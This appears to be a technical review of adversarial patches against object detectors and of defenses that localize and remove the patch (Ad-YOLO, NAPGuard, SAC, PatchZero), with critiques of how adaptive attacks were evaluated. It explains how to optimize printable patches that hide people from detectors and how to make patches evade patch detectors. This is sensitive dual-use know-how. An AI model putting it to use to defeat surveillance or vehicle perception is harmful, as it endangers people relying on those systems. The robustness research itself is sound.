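# Patch localization and removal as a defense for object detectors

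## Object detectors, adversarial patches and the idea of removing the patch first

An object detector is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a list of the objects in it with their positions. Driverless cars and surveillance cameras depend on them. An adversarial patch is a bounded region of the image, often a printed square, whose pixels an attacker has optimized to make the detector err, for instance by missing the person who carries it. One family of defenses searches the image for the patch and paints over it before the detector runs. Designers of these defenses report large gains, even against attackers who know the defense. In later tests, other researchers found much smaller gains, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each test measured and which attack it used.

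### What a detector outputs and how researchers score it

For every object it finds, a detector returns a rectangle (the bounding box), a class such as "person", and a confidence between 0 and 1. How it computes these matters for the attacks. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) describes the output of YOLOv2, a typical one-stage detector, as a grid 32 times coarser than the image, with five candidate boxes in each cell. Each candidate is a vector containing the box's offset, width and height, an objectness score (the probability that the box contains any object) and one score per class. The final confidence is the objectness score multiplied by the class score. A 416 × 416 pixel image yields 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 candidates, and a confidence threshold discards nearly all of them. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that might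 hold an object, then classify each region and refine its box.

A predicted box rarely matches the one a human annotator drew exactly, so testers compute the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The usual threshold for a correct box is 0.5. A box of exactly the right size meets it if the box is shifted sideways by less than a third of its width.

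Average precision (AP) condenses the whole ranked list of boxes for one class into a single number. *End-to-end training of object class detectors for mean average precision* (2016) sets out the steps. Rank the boxes by confidence and walk down the list. After each box, compute precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects found so far). Plot one against the other, fill in the dips by replacing each precision with the highest value at the same or greater recall, and take the area under the curve. Suppose the test images contain four people and the detector returns five boxes:

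| Confidence | Correct at IoU 0.5? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 | 1/4 |
| 0.90 | yes | 2/2 | 2/4 |
| 0.70 | no | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| 0.60 | yes | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 0.40 | no | 3/5 | 3/4 |

Precision is 1 over the first half of the recall range, 0.75 over the third quarter, and 0 over the last, because the detector never finds the fourth person. The AP is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.6875, or 68.75%. If a patch hides the second person and the 0.90 box disappears, AP drops to 41.7%. If the detector instead finds the same three people but the patch triggers three false boxes at confidence 0.99, AP drops to 32.1%. Readers cannot tell from a low AP alone whether the detector missed people or reported people who were not there.

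mAP is the mean of AP over all classes. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) gives two common versions, one with the IoU threshold fixed at 0.5 and one averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The patch literature mostly uses AP50, which is AP at the 0.5 threshold, and sometimes calls it simply "mAP". Tests on pedestrians report AP for the person class alone. Physical trials often report an attack success rate instead. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) count an attack as successful when no person box with confidence above 0.5 overlaps the true box by more than 0.5. A person detected at confidence 0.45 therefore counts as hidden under their measure but still contributes to AP, so one figure can change without the other.

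### The patch attack as an optimization

The attacker's problem has a compact form, which Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Segment and Complete*, write as

$$\hat{P}(x,l)=\arg\max_{\|P\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(h(A(x,l,P)),\,y\big)$$

Here *x* is the image, *l* is a location, and *A* is the operation that pastes patch *P* there. The detector is *h*, and *y* is the true boxes and classes. The loss is the one used to train the detector, which is small when the output is right and large when it is wrong. The bound ε limits how far each pixel may change. Patch attackers usually set it to 1, the full range of pixel values, because a printed board completely covers whatever is behind it. This leaves the patch's area as the main constraint.

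The standard solver is projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes how the loss responds to each patch pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, clips the result to the allowed range, and repeats. Liu and colleagues run 200 steps of size 0.01. The detector's weights stay fixed.

As written, the formula produces a patch for one image and one location. A universal patch has to work on images the attacker has never seen, so the attacker optimizes the average loss over many training images and over random rotations, scalings and positions. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (Sharma, Bian and colleagues, 2022) describes this technique, called expectation over transformation. Liu and colleagues chose the image-specific attack because it is stronger, but an image-specific patch is of little use to someone who wants to print it and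 walk past a camera.

Attacks also differ in their goals. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, distinguish hiding attacks, which make the detector miss an object, from appearing attacks, which make it mistake the patch for an object that is not there. Most research on person detection concerns hiding attacks.

The patch that Thys and colleagues published in 2019 is the reference case. Earlier physical attacks on detectors had targeted stop signs, which all look alike; people vary in clothing, pose and size. Thys and colleagues ran YOLOv2 over the Inria pedestrian photographs, pasted the current patch at a fixed position on every person it found, and adjusted the patch to minimize

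$$L=\alpha L_{nps}+\beta L_{tv}+L_{obj}$$

The loss used to optimize the patch has three terms. The first penalizes colors that a printer cannot reproduce, the second penalizes abrupt changes between neighboring pixels, and the third is the highest objectness score left in the image. During optimization, the patch was rotated by up to 20 degrees and its size, brightness, contrast and noise were varied so that it would still work when filmed.

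The patch cut recall on the test photographs from 100% to 26.46%. The starting figure is 100% by construction, because the researchers used the detector's own boxes on the clean images as ground truth. A square of random noise left recall at 87.14%, so occlusion explains only a small part of the drop. Minimizing the person-class score instead of objectness was much less effective, leaving recall at 77.58%. The researchers also printed the patch at about 40 by 40 cm and filmed people holding it. It generally worked if held in the right place, though they give no success rate for the footage. The patch transferred poorly to detectors of a different design, such as Faster R-CNN.

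Most later work calls this attack AdvPatch, and testers such as Zhang and colleagues rerun the method against the detector they are studying. They report that each side of the standard square patch is 0.2 times the diagonal of the person's box. For a box 100 pixels wide and 240 high, the patch is 52 pixels on a side and covers about 11% of the box. *PatchBlock* (2026) still uses the attack, under the name AdvYOLO, to evaluate a new defense on Inria.

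A patch on the chest stops working when the wearer turns around. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, addressed this with a repeating pattern that covers a whole T-shirt, skirt or dress, so the camera sees it from any side. Attackers have since put much of their effort into such adversarial textures, and *AdvTiles* (2026) describes the field as having moved from localized patches to full-body textures. These textures are hard for any removal-based defense to handle, because blanking out the garment also hides most of the person.

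### Why a small patch disturbs distant detections

A patch can suppress detection of objects it does not touch, not just of a person wearing it. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, isolated this effect by pasting a 100 × 100 patch in the top-left corner of 416 × 416 images, covering less than 6% of the area. They kept only images in which no object of the attacked class overlapped the corner, and optimized the patch to make YOLOv2 miss objects of that class. Averaged over classes, mAP fell from 76.04 to 55.42. They discarded false boxes at the patch, so the fall reflects missed objects. A universal patch for each class, trained on half of the images and tested on the other half, was about as effective.

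This happens because fast detectors process the whole image in a single pass, and the neurons in their last layers have receptive fields (the part of the image that can influence a neuron) that span all of it. Ordinarily this helps, since an object's surroundings carry information about what it is, but it also lets a patch in the corner influence every box in the scene.

*Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) reports a larger effect, in which a patch placed anywhere in the image cut a YOLO detector's mAP from 65.70 to 0.02. That figure should be discounted somewhat, for two reasons. Sharma and colleagues relay the criticism that the attack, DPatch, used pixel values outside the displayable range, so the result was not an actual image. Saha and colleagues, whose own 20-point drop is the more careful measurement, also warn that false boxes at the patch can dominate mAP.

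Shrinking a detector's receptive fields could cut off the patch's influence inside the network, but when Saha and colleagues did this by replacing the filters in YOLOv2's later layers with 1 × 1 filters, accuracy on clean images became poor. Removing the patch from the image avoids this trade-off because the patch's pixels never enter the network. In one of their controls, a plain white square in the same corner did not reduce accuracy, which is some evidence that a blanked region does no harm of its own.

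### Localize, fill, detect

*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) describes localizing the patch and then masking or inpainting it as one prevailing defense paradigm. The defender places a front-end, a stage that processes the image, before an unchanged detector. Within it, a localizer decides which pixels belong to a patch and returns a patch mask *M*, a black-and-white map equal to 1 on those pixels and 0 elsewhere. A fill step overwrites the marked pixels with some content *c*, and the detector runs on the result:

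$$\hat{x}=x\odot(1-M)+c\odot M,\qquad \text{output}=h(\hat{x})$$

The symbol ⊙ stands for pixel-by-pixel multiplication. SAC, the defense by Liu and colleagues, fills the patch region with black. *PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) uses the dataset's average pixel value, and other defenses inpaint, synthesizing plausible content from the surroundings. The designs differ more in the localizer. Some apply a fixed rule, marking regions with steep brightness changes or high entropy (a measure of how disordered the pixel values are). Others train a network on examples of patches. Ad-YOLO, a close variant, has no separate stage and instead adds "patch" to the classes that the detector itself recognizes.

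Much of a front-end's appeal is practical. It leaves the detector's weights unchanged, so an operator can add one to a model that would be expensive or impossible to retrain. Ad-YOLO lacks this advantage. A front-end should also have little effect on clean accuracy, the score on images without an attack. When the localizer finds nothing, *M* is zero everywhere, so the detector receives the original image and its output does not change. Liu and colleagues measured the same clean mAP with and without their front-end on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs.

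The defense then depends on how accurate the mask is. If the localizer misses the patch or leaves part of its edge uncovered, adversarial pixels still reach the detector. Xu and colleagues found that their localizer occasionally missed pixels at the border, so they enlarge every mask by a few pixels. If the localizer marks too much, it erases real objects, which can hide a person as effectively as the attack would have. Zheng and colleagues show masks from existing defenses that wrongly cover parts of the background.

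When the patch is on a person, the fill hides part of that person even if the mask is perfect, which limits how much detection can recover. Testers can measure this limit by removing exactly the true patch region and running the detector on the resulting images. Its score, the perfect-mask ceiling, is the highest any localizer with the same fill can achieve. The gap between this ceiling and the score of the undefended detector, meaning the same detector with ordinary training and no front-end, is the most that better localization can add.

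### Attacks that know the defense

A tester can optimize the patch in two ways. In a detector-only attack (also called "non-adaptive" or "downstream-only"), the tester optimizes the patch to maximize the loss of the detector *h*, ignoring the front-end. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows both parts and maximizes the loss of the whole chain, *h*(*g*(*A*(*x*, *l*, *P*))), where *g* is the front-end. The detector-only objective does not penalize features that the localizer picks up, so good scores against this attack are only weak evidence that the defense would withstand an attacker who knows the front-end.

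The adaptive attack is hard to run because a typical localizer uses a hard threshold. It assigns each pixel a probability of belonging to a patch, then converts the probabilities to a mask, for example by setting *M* = 1 wherever the probability exceeds 0.5. PGD uses the gradient of the loss with respect to each patch pixel, but the threshold's derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist. If the localizer has marked the whole patch, the fill has replaced all its pixels, so a small change to one of them alters neither the mask nor the filled image. The gradient is then exactly zero, PGD leaves the patch unchanged, and the tester records a high score that looks like robustness.

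*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed how often missing or useless gradients had misled people into thinking a defense was robust. It examined nine defenses for image classifiers, all accepted at one leading conference and presented as robust to attackers with full knowledge of the system. Seven relied on attackers not having useful gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and the other partially.

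Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) lets an attacker approximate gradients through defense steps that have no usable derivative. The attacker runs the defense unchanged in the forward pass, then replaces each such step with a similar smooth function in the backward pass, when computing gradients. The simplest replacement is the identity, which treats the step's output as equal to its input. This is called the straight-through estimator. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, but over many iterations they still lead to a working attack. Using the replacement in both passes worked far less well or not at all.

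The choice of substitute is a judgment call. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) says it may be "an engineered guess". The identity seems a poor substitute for an entire removal front-end. Athalye and colleagues justify it by assuming that *g*(*x*) is close to *x*, which is reasonable for a mild denoising filter but false for the pixels that a front-end blanks. Liu and colleagues applied the straight-through estimator only to the thresholding operations inside SAC. Xu and colleagues replaced PatchZero's threshold with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, and believe that this makes the attack stronger than using the identity.

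These choices matter because, as Athalye and colleagues point out, an attacker needs only one working attack to break a defense, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. A front-end may survive its designers' own adaptive attack because the defense is strong or because the substitute gradient was weak.

### Training the detector on attacks instead

The main alternative to removal changes the detector and leaves the image alone. Adversarial training generates attacks against the model while it is learning and trains it on the results. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, give the version for patches on detectors, which in the notation used above reads

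$$\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{P}\ \mathcal{L}\big(h_\theta(A(x,l,P)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximization is the patch attack from before, run against the current weights θ. The outer minimization adjusts those weights so that the worst patch found does as little harm as possible, on average over the training images. Done naively, this takes a lot of computation because every training step includes an attack, and a model hardened against one kind of attack often does poorly against kinds not used in training. However, the method has no hard threshold. Athalye and colleagues, who studied it on classifiers with faint noise spread over the whole image, concluded that it does not obfuscate gradients, so an attacker can run PGD directly on the trained model without guessing at a substitute.

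## Designers' tests of detectors that recognize patches: Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard

Like adversarial training, Ad-YOLO changes the detector itself. In *Adversarial YOLO*, Ji, Feng and colleagues (2021) observed that YOLOv2 detects objects with overlapping boxes well, and reasoned that it could learn to report a person and the patch on that person's chest as two objects. NAPGuard, published three years later, is a separate detector that detects only patches, which an operator can then blank out. Both defenses are trained on example patches, so their test scores depend heavily on how closely the test patches resemble the training ones.

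### One more class in the last layer

With *n* object classes, YOLOv2 describes each candidate box with 5 + *n* numbers. To make Ad-YOLO, Ji and colleagues changed only the last layer, adding one number per box to score a new class, "patch". For Pascal VOC, a photo collection with 20 classes, *YOLO9000* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2016) specifies five boxes per grid cell, which gives 5 × (5 + 20) = 125 outputs. The extra class raises this to 5 × 26 = 130. Over a 13 × 13 grid, the total grows from 21,125 numbers to 21,970, so the defense adds almost nothing to the running time.

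The training loss is YOLOv2's loss plus a term for the new class. Ji and colleagues trained on Pascal VOC, clean Inria pedestrian images, and Inria images with patches pasted in. The labels for the patched images mark both the patches and the people, which trains the network to still detect a person who is wearing a patch.

Ad-YOLO does not mask or fill the patch, so the patch's pixels enter the network as they would without a defense. The network detects the person only if its retrained weights work despite those pixels. The "patch" box is a by-product that an operator could use as an alarm. Zheng and colleagues later benchmarked Ad-YOLO by converting its patch boxes into a mask and filling them in, so their scores are for a removal front-end that Ji and colleagues did not propose.

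### Two hundred patches from twenty runs

Ji and colleagues built their own collection of patches, Inria-Patch. They trained YOLOv2 on Pascal VOC to get a first model, *M*₀, and attacked it with the method of Thys and colleagues. They then pasted the resulting patches onto Inria images, retrained YOLOv2 with those images to get *M*₁, and attacked *M*₁. Two more rounds produced *M*₂ and *M*₃. They attacked each of the four models five times, from a different starting point each time, and saved ten patches at regular intervals during each attack. They used 160 of the 200 patches to train Ad-YOLO and 40 to test it.

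The retraining was meant to produce varied patches, since patches made against the same model look much alike and those made against different models look very different. This limits what the 40 test patches can show. Each model accounts for 50 of the 200 patches, so whichever 40 Ji and colleagues held back, the training set contained at least ten made against each model. Every "unseen" patch therefore closely resembled some of the training patches. All 200 also came from one attack method and one detector design.

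### Ad-YOLO's scores

Ad-YOLO lost little accuracy on clean images. On Pascal VOC, mAP fell from 73.05 to 72.35, with AP for individual classes rising or falling by up to about four points. Person AP on clean Inria test images fell from 88.13 to 86.91. On test images with held-out patches, AP for the patch class was 83.91.

For the main test, Ji and colleagues optimized one patch against plain YOLOv2 and another against Ad-YOLO, then measured each detector under its own patch. Person AP was 33.93 for YOLOv2 and 80.31 for Ad-YOLO, a gain of 46 points. They also tried the Inria-Patch patches on people and patches from the training set and outside it:

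| Inria images | Patches | Ad-YOLO's person AP |
|---|---|---|
| Test | None | 86.91 |
| Training | Training | 79.70 |
| Test | Training | 78.70 |
| Training | Held out | 78.63 |
| Test | Held out | 77.82 |
| Test | Optimized against Ad-YOLO | 80.31 |

The patch designed to defeat Ad-YOLO (last row) should have done the most damage, but it did less than patches designed to defeat other models, including patches that Ad-YOLO had trained on. An attacker with full access to Ad-YOLO could use one of those older patches, so 80.31 cannot be its worst-case score. The gap is only two or three points, and differences in how the tests placed the patches might explain it. Still, the result suggests that the optimization against Ad-YOLO went badly, and a better one might have found a much more damaging patch.

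It is also unclear how much the patch class contributes, because Ad-YOLO not only has that class but was also trained on many patched people labeled "person", unlike plain YOLOv2. Training a detector on the same images without the patch label would have separated the two effects. The closest comparison in the paper is with the adversarially trained models *M*₁ to *M*₃, which did worse under attack but had trained on patches from fewer models.

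### A white-box attack with an unchanged objective

Ji and colleagues call their attack "white-box", meaning the attacker can see the model's weights and compute gradients through them. Athalye and colleagues require an adaptive attack to exploit knowledge of the defense, in addition to having access.

Ad-YOLO has no hard threshold to block the gradients, so an attacker can compute them. But the attack by Ji and colleagues did not account for the patch class that makes Ad-YOLO different. They reused the objectness loss of Thys and colleagues because it had worked best in the earlier experiments, which were on a YOLOv2 with no patch class.

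Ad-YOLO adds a patch class, so its training raises objectness for patches as well as for people. Objectness is a single score for each box, whatever the box contains, so an attacker who minimizes the highest objectness in the image must hide both the patch and the person. An attacker who only wants to avoid being counted as a person doesn't need to hide the patch, and could use a loss that targets only the person score. The detector could then still report the patch.

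Such an attack might make Ad-YOLO switch a person's class to "patch", the obvious alternative. Thys and colleagues found that minimizing the class score tends to switch "person" to some other class, and one of their patches ended up looking like a teddy bear, a class that their detector knew. It is uncertain whether this would beat the objectness attack, since class-score attacks were much weaker on plain YOLOv2. A system that raises an alarm at every patch box would also catch it. Ji and colleagues did not try this attack, and they show only one patch optimized against Ad-YOLO. Athalye and colleagues suggest running many attacks and keeping the most damaging one for each image.

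So the attacker had access to the defense, but the attack was hardly designed around it, which is a common failing in such tests. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defenses whose designers had attempted adaptive tests. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and must be tuned to each defense. Zheng and colleagues do not list Ad-YOLO among the defenses whose original papers discuss adaptive attacks. When Li and colleagues rebuilt Ad-YOLO on a different detector and attacked it adaptively, the gain over no defense was under two points.

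The physical evidence is even weaker. Ji and colleagues printed some of the 40 held-out patches and photographed people wearing them on their chests in two scenes. In the four pairs of pictures they show, YOLOv2 misses people whom Ad-YOLO finds, and Ad-YOLO marks the patch too. Ad-YOLO can therefore recognize a patch that has been printed and photographed, but four pairs give little indication of how often it does. A defense that failed on 30% of pictures would still get four in a row right about a quarter of the time. The printed patches were made to attack *M*₀ to *M*₃, so these scenes do not test Ad-YOLO against an attacker who knows about it.

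### NAPGuard and patches that look like pictures

Every patch in Inria-Patch is a garish abstract pattern. Attackers have since used image generators to make naturalistic patches, which are constrained to look like ordinary pictures, such as a dog or a flower. In *NAPGuard*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set out to detect these. They modified YOLOv5, a later detector in the same family, to detect a single class, "patch". A fill step can then cover the regions it boxes before the image goes to any object detector.

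They changed the training on the theory that a patch's adversarial effect lies mostly in its high-frequency components, meaning fine detail and sharp edges. In a naturalistic patch this detail resembles the surroundings more closely, which would make it harder to pick out. So for each training image *x* they make a sharpened copy, *G*(*x*) = *x* − ∇²*x*, where ∇² is the Laplacian, a filter that responds where a pixel differs from its neighbors. Sharpening gives the background strong fine detail too, so the patch stands out less. The network then minimizes, averaged over the training images,

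$$(1-\alpha)\,L_d(x)+\alpha\,L_d(G(x))+\beta\,\|F(x)-F(G(x))\|^2$$

Here *L_d* is the ordinary detection loss and *F* is the output of the network's feature-extracting layers. The second term trains the network to find patches in the sharpened copy. The third penalizes it for computing different features from the two versions, which encourages it to rely on cues that survive sharpening. Wu and colleagues set α to 0.4 and β to 10.

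A second component processes incoming images when the detector is in use. It extracts an image's low frequencies, marks the pixels where they are unusually strong, and blurs the original image at those pixels. The blurring is meant to suppress natural-looking content so that the adversarial detail stands out.

Wu and colleagues assembled GAP, a dataset of 9,266 images with 25 patches from eight published attacks; 15 of the patches are naturalistic. GAP is a harder test of generalization than Inria-Patch. Only seven of the 25 patches appear in the training images, according to the supplement to *NAPGuard* (2024). Five were made with T-SEA, an attack designed to transfer between detectors, and two are dog pictures made with an attack called GNAP. The T-SEA patches account for more than 90% of the training images. The scores below are AP50 for finding the patch. "Plain patch detector" is the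 single-class YOLOv5 without the two additions. Wu and colleagues retrained Ad-YOLO on the same patches with the same YOLOv5 architecture.

| Attack | Naturalistic? | Ad-YOLO, retrained | Plain patch detector | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | No | 94.79 | 99.42 | 98.37 |
| AdvPatch | No | 47.69 | 87.83 | 96.95 |
| AdvCloak | No | 10.29 | 59.94 | 92.24 |
| AdvTshirt | No | 35.89 | 42.07 | 69.53 |
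| AdvTexture | No | 77.03 | 69.51 | 94.20 |
| GNAP | Yes | 34.04 | 68.00 | 88.27 |
| DM-NAP | Yes | 40.51 | 54.48 | 98.66 |
| LAP | Yes | 17.74 | 36.23 | 86.07 |

On naturalistic patches, NAPGuard averages 91.0 and Ad-YOLO 30.8, which is the 60-point improvement that Wu and colleagues highlight. Some of it comes from dropping the other classes, since the plain patch detector already averages 52.9. Wu and colleagues suggest that learning 80 ordinary classes alongside "patch" keeps Ad-YOLO from learning what patches look like. Two other defenses, SAC and PatchZero, scored zero on the naturalistic patches, but Wu and colleagues trained them on different patches, so that comparison is weak evidence.

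Nearly all of the remaining gain comes from the training loss, which raised AP on the whole test set from 76.84 to 91.89. Blurring added another 0.35. The results also depend a good deal on the underlying network. When built on YOLOv3 instead of YOLOv5, the method raised the average on naturalistic patches by 15.8 points, to about 64. On a very small version of YOLOv3, it raised the average by 2.6 points, to about 28.

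The theory behind the loss is disputed. Zheng and colleagues found little difference in high-frequency content between naturalistic patches and others, and attribute the difficulty to naturalistic patches being unlike the training data. Wu and colleagues' results are consistent with both explanations, because training on sharpened copies also gives the network more varied examples.

### Finding the patch and recovering the object

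These scores measure whether NAPGuard finds the patch, but a user of the object detector cares whether it finds the person. The main paper doesn't report this, but the supplement to *NAPGuard* includes one test. Wu and colleagues set the detected regions to zero and ran an ordinary YOLOv5 on the result. Object AP50 rose from 1.20 to 78.86 under T-SEA and from 49.65 to 80.15 under AdvPatch. The average gain was 44 points for conspicuous patches and 19 for naturalistic ones.

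The gain was smaller on naturalistic patches partly because some of them did little harm. With one flower patch, the undefended detector still scored 74.59, and removing the patch raised the score to 84.29. The table doesn't give scores for clean images or for removal with a perfect mask, so it is hard to say how much of the possible recovery NAPGuard achieved.

Good patch detection did not reliably lead to good object detection. NAPGuard detected an anime-style patch with a patch AP of 99.04, but object AP afterward was 71.12. On AdvTshirt, its patch AP was much lower, at 69.53, yet object AP afterward was higher, at 75.12. The two sets of images were prepared slightly differently, which may account for some of this, but Zheng and colleagues later found the same mismatch across many defenses.

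Wu and colleagues left real-world trials to future work, and they ran no attack that takes NAPGuard into account. Every patch in GAP comes from an earlier paper and was designed to fool an object detector, without regard to patch detectors. A patch that targets both would not be hard to design. The patch detector's confidence score is differentiable, so an attacker can add it to the loss and lower it together with the object detector's score for the person. Zheng and colleagues later used this method in their adaptive attacks on NAPGuard and Ad-YOLO.

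## Designers' tests of trained patch segmenters: SAC and PatchZero

An attacker can optimize a patch to lower both a patch detector's confidence and the object detector's score for a person. To prepare for this, SAC and PatchZero attack their own localizers during training. Both localizers are segmenters, networks that give every pixel a probability of belonging to a patch, so the mask can follow the patch's outline instead of being a rectangle. In both papers' own tests, the finished defense still recovered most of the lost accuracy under adaptive attacks.

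### Training SAC's segmenter against itself

The segmenter in SAC (Segment and Complete) is a small U-Net, a network that compresses an image in steps, then expands it back to full resolution, with one output per pixel. Liu and colleagues trained it in two phases. They began by attacking object detectors to make 55,000 images, each with a 100 × 100 patch, and used 50,000 for training and 5,000 for validation. During training, they swapped each attacked image for its clean original 30% of the time so that the segmenter would also learn to leave clean images alone. The loss was binary cross-entropy, the sum over all pixels of the negative logarithm of the probability that the segmenter assigned to the right answer.

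This phase teaches the segmenter what patches look like when the attacker ignores it. An adaptive attacker's patches look different, so Liu and colleagues added a phase they call self adversarial training, in which the segmenter trains on patches optimized to fool it. Write *S*<sub>θ</sub> for the segmenter with weights θ, and *M* for the correct mask. The attack is

$$\hat{P}_{s}(x,l)=\arg\max_{\|P\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}_{BCE}\big(S_\theta(A(x,l,P)),\,M\big)$$

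and the training problem is

$$\min_\theta\ \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathcal{L}_{BCE}\big(S_\theta(x),\,0\big)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{x,l}\,\mathcal{L}_{BCE}\big(S_\theta(A(x,l,\hat{P}_{s}(x,l))),\,M\big)$$

The 0 stands for an empty mask, the correct output for a clean image, and λ is 0.3. This is adversarial training applied to the localizer instead of the object detector.

The procedure needs no human labels, so it can use any set of photographs. An attack on an object detector needs the true boxes and classes because the attacker has to know which outputs are wrong. Here the correct output is the mask *M*, and whoever pasted the patch at location *l* already knows it.

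Self adversarial training also doesn't need an object detector, since *h* appears in neither formula. Each attack step computes gradients through the small U-Net alone, and the trained segmenter isn't tied to one detector. The training still takes a lot of computation. A single pass on COCO, with 200 attack steps per patch, took about eight hours on ten GPUs, while the first phase took about three hours on one.

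However, because self adversarial training leaves out the detector, its training patches only have to escape the segmenter and need not harm detection. Taken literally, the best such patch would leave the photograph unchanged, so no segmenter could mark it, but it would also be harmless. The patches that matter for security resemble ordinary image content and still disrupt the detector, and self adversarial training covers those only if the attack happens to produce them.

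SAC makes a first mask by marking every pixel with a patch probability above 0.5. A shape-completion step then finds all squares, from a preset list of sizes, that closely match this mask and adds them to it. Liu and colleagues prove that the completed mask covers the whole patch if the first mask is accurate enough. Finally, SAC blackens the masked region.

### How much accuracy SAC recovers

Liu and colleagues tested SAC as a preprocessing step for Faster R-CNN on 1,000 images from COCO and 1,000 from xView, a collection of overhead imagery. They pasted one square patch at a random location in each image, ran the attack for 200 steps, and averaged the results over three rounds with different locations. They measured mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. On clean images, the scores were 49.0 on COCO and 27.2 on xView, both with and without SAC.

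| Images | Patch size | Undefended | SAC, detector-only attack | SAC, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 75 × 75 | 19.8 | 45.7 | 43.6 |
| COCO | 100 × 100 | 14.4 | 45.0 | 44.0 |
| COCO | 125 × 125 | 9.9 | 40.7 | 39.2 |
| xView | 50 × 50 | 8.4 | 25.3 | 24.4 |
| xView | 75 × 75 | 7.1 | 23.6 | 23.0 |
| xView | 100 × 100 | 5.3 | 23.2 | 22.1 |

A 100 × 100 patch lowers the undefended detector's score on COCO by 34.6 points. SAC recovers 30.6 of those points when the attack targets only the detector, and 29.6 when the attacker knows about the defense and adapts to it.

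Two simpler filters scored nearly as well as SAC under the detector-only attack, but much worse once the attacker knew about them. On COCO, JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, scored 37.2 under the detector-only attack and 18.0 under the adaptive one. A smoothing filter fell from 38.1 to 17.5.

However, the filters were easier to attack. They change the image only mildly, so the identity function's gradient is a good substitute for theirs. SAC has several hard thresholds, one in the segmenter and more in the shape completion, so its one-point drop may be partly due to poor gradient approximations at some of them.

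Liu and colleagues tried three versions of the adaptive attack and reported results from the strongest, which uses the straight-through estimator at the thresholds. Their supplement describes the other two. One also approximated gradients through shape completion's search, which accepts progressively looser matches when no square matches at first. The other replaced one of the thresholds with a smooth function. Both changes seemed likely to strengthen the attack, but in most configurations they weakened it. On 200 xView images, they left SAC's mAP as much as seven and nine points higher than the straight-through version did. Seemingly minor choices in the attack can thus change the measured robustness by far more than the one point that separates the two attacks in the COCO results.

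The results also suggest that the strongest of the three attacks wasn't finding the most damaging patches. On COCO, the 100 × 100 patch did slightly less damage to SAC than the 75 × 75 patch (44.0 against 43.6). It should do at least as much, because an attacker who controls a 100 × 100 square can always alter a 75 × 75 square inside it and leave the rest alone. The difference is within the noise of the experiment, but the same reversal appears when Liu and colleagues use a different attack (43.5 against 42.2) and again with a different object detector (38.5 against 37.9), where the spread between rounds was only 0.1 or 0.2. The likely cause is that the segmenter's first training phase used 100 × 100 patches, so it is best at finding those. A good attack would have worked around this. These gaps are small and don't show how much damage a better attack could do, but Zheng and colleagues later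 ran their own adaptive attacks and reported that SAC was easy to bypass.

### What each part of SAC contributes

Liu and colleagues repeated the adaptive attack with parts of SAC removed. These are the scores for 100 × 100 patches:

| Defense | COCO | xView |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 5.3 |
| Segmenter after the first phase | 18.7 | 11.1 |
| With self adversarial training | 40.5 | 15.4 |
| With shape completion as well (full SAC) | 44.0 | 22.1 |

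Training a segmenter on 50,000 examples of patches improves results on COCO by only 4.3 points against an attacker who knows about the segmenter, and by 3.2 points with a 125 × 125 patch. This result is also relevant to NAPGuard and Ad-YOLO, because their designers trained them only on patches made without accounting for a patch detector.

Self adversarial training accounts for nearly three quarters of the gain on COCO. On xView it adds only 4.3 points, while shape completion adds 6.7. I don't expect the xView gain to carry over so easily to real-world patches, because shape completion relies on assumptions that the test satisfied exactly.

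The test patches were square, and their sizes were all on SAC's preset list. Liu and colleagues had also tuned the matching rule on 200 xView validation images under adaptive attack, where scores for the same 100 × 100 patch varied between 12.1 and 17.9 depending on the settings.

The optimized patches changed with the version of the defense under attack. Against the segmenter alone, they had noise spread over the whole square. With shape completion added, the noise became more structured, apparently because scattered gaps in the mask no longer helped the attack once shape completion filled them in.

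### Patches and detectors that SAC had not trained on

Liu and colleagues also attacked SAC with circular, rectangular, diamond-shaped, triangular and elliptical patches of the same area as the square ones. Shape completion still assumed square patches, so for this test they masked every pixel marked by either the segmenter or the completion step. They report that SAC stayed robust, though the mask was sometimes larger than the patch because SAC covered round or narrow regions with squares.

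Liu and colleagues also tested SAC on fainter patches, lowering the limit ε on each pixel's change in steps from 1 to 0.1 on xView without retraining. Smaller changes give the segmenter less to find but also affect the detector less. SAC did worse as the patches faded but still beat the undefended detector by a clear margin. The attack was somewhat limited by its step size. Its 200 steps of ε/200 could move a pixel by at most ε in total, while the steps in the main experiment added up to twice the limit, which left room to change direction.

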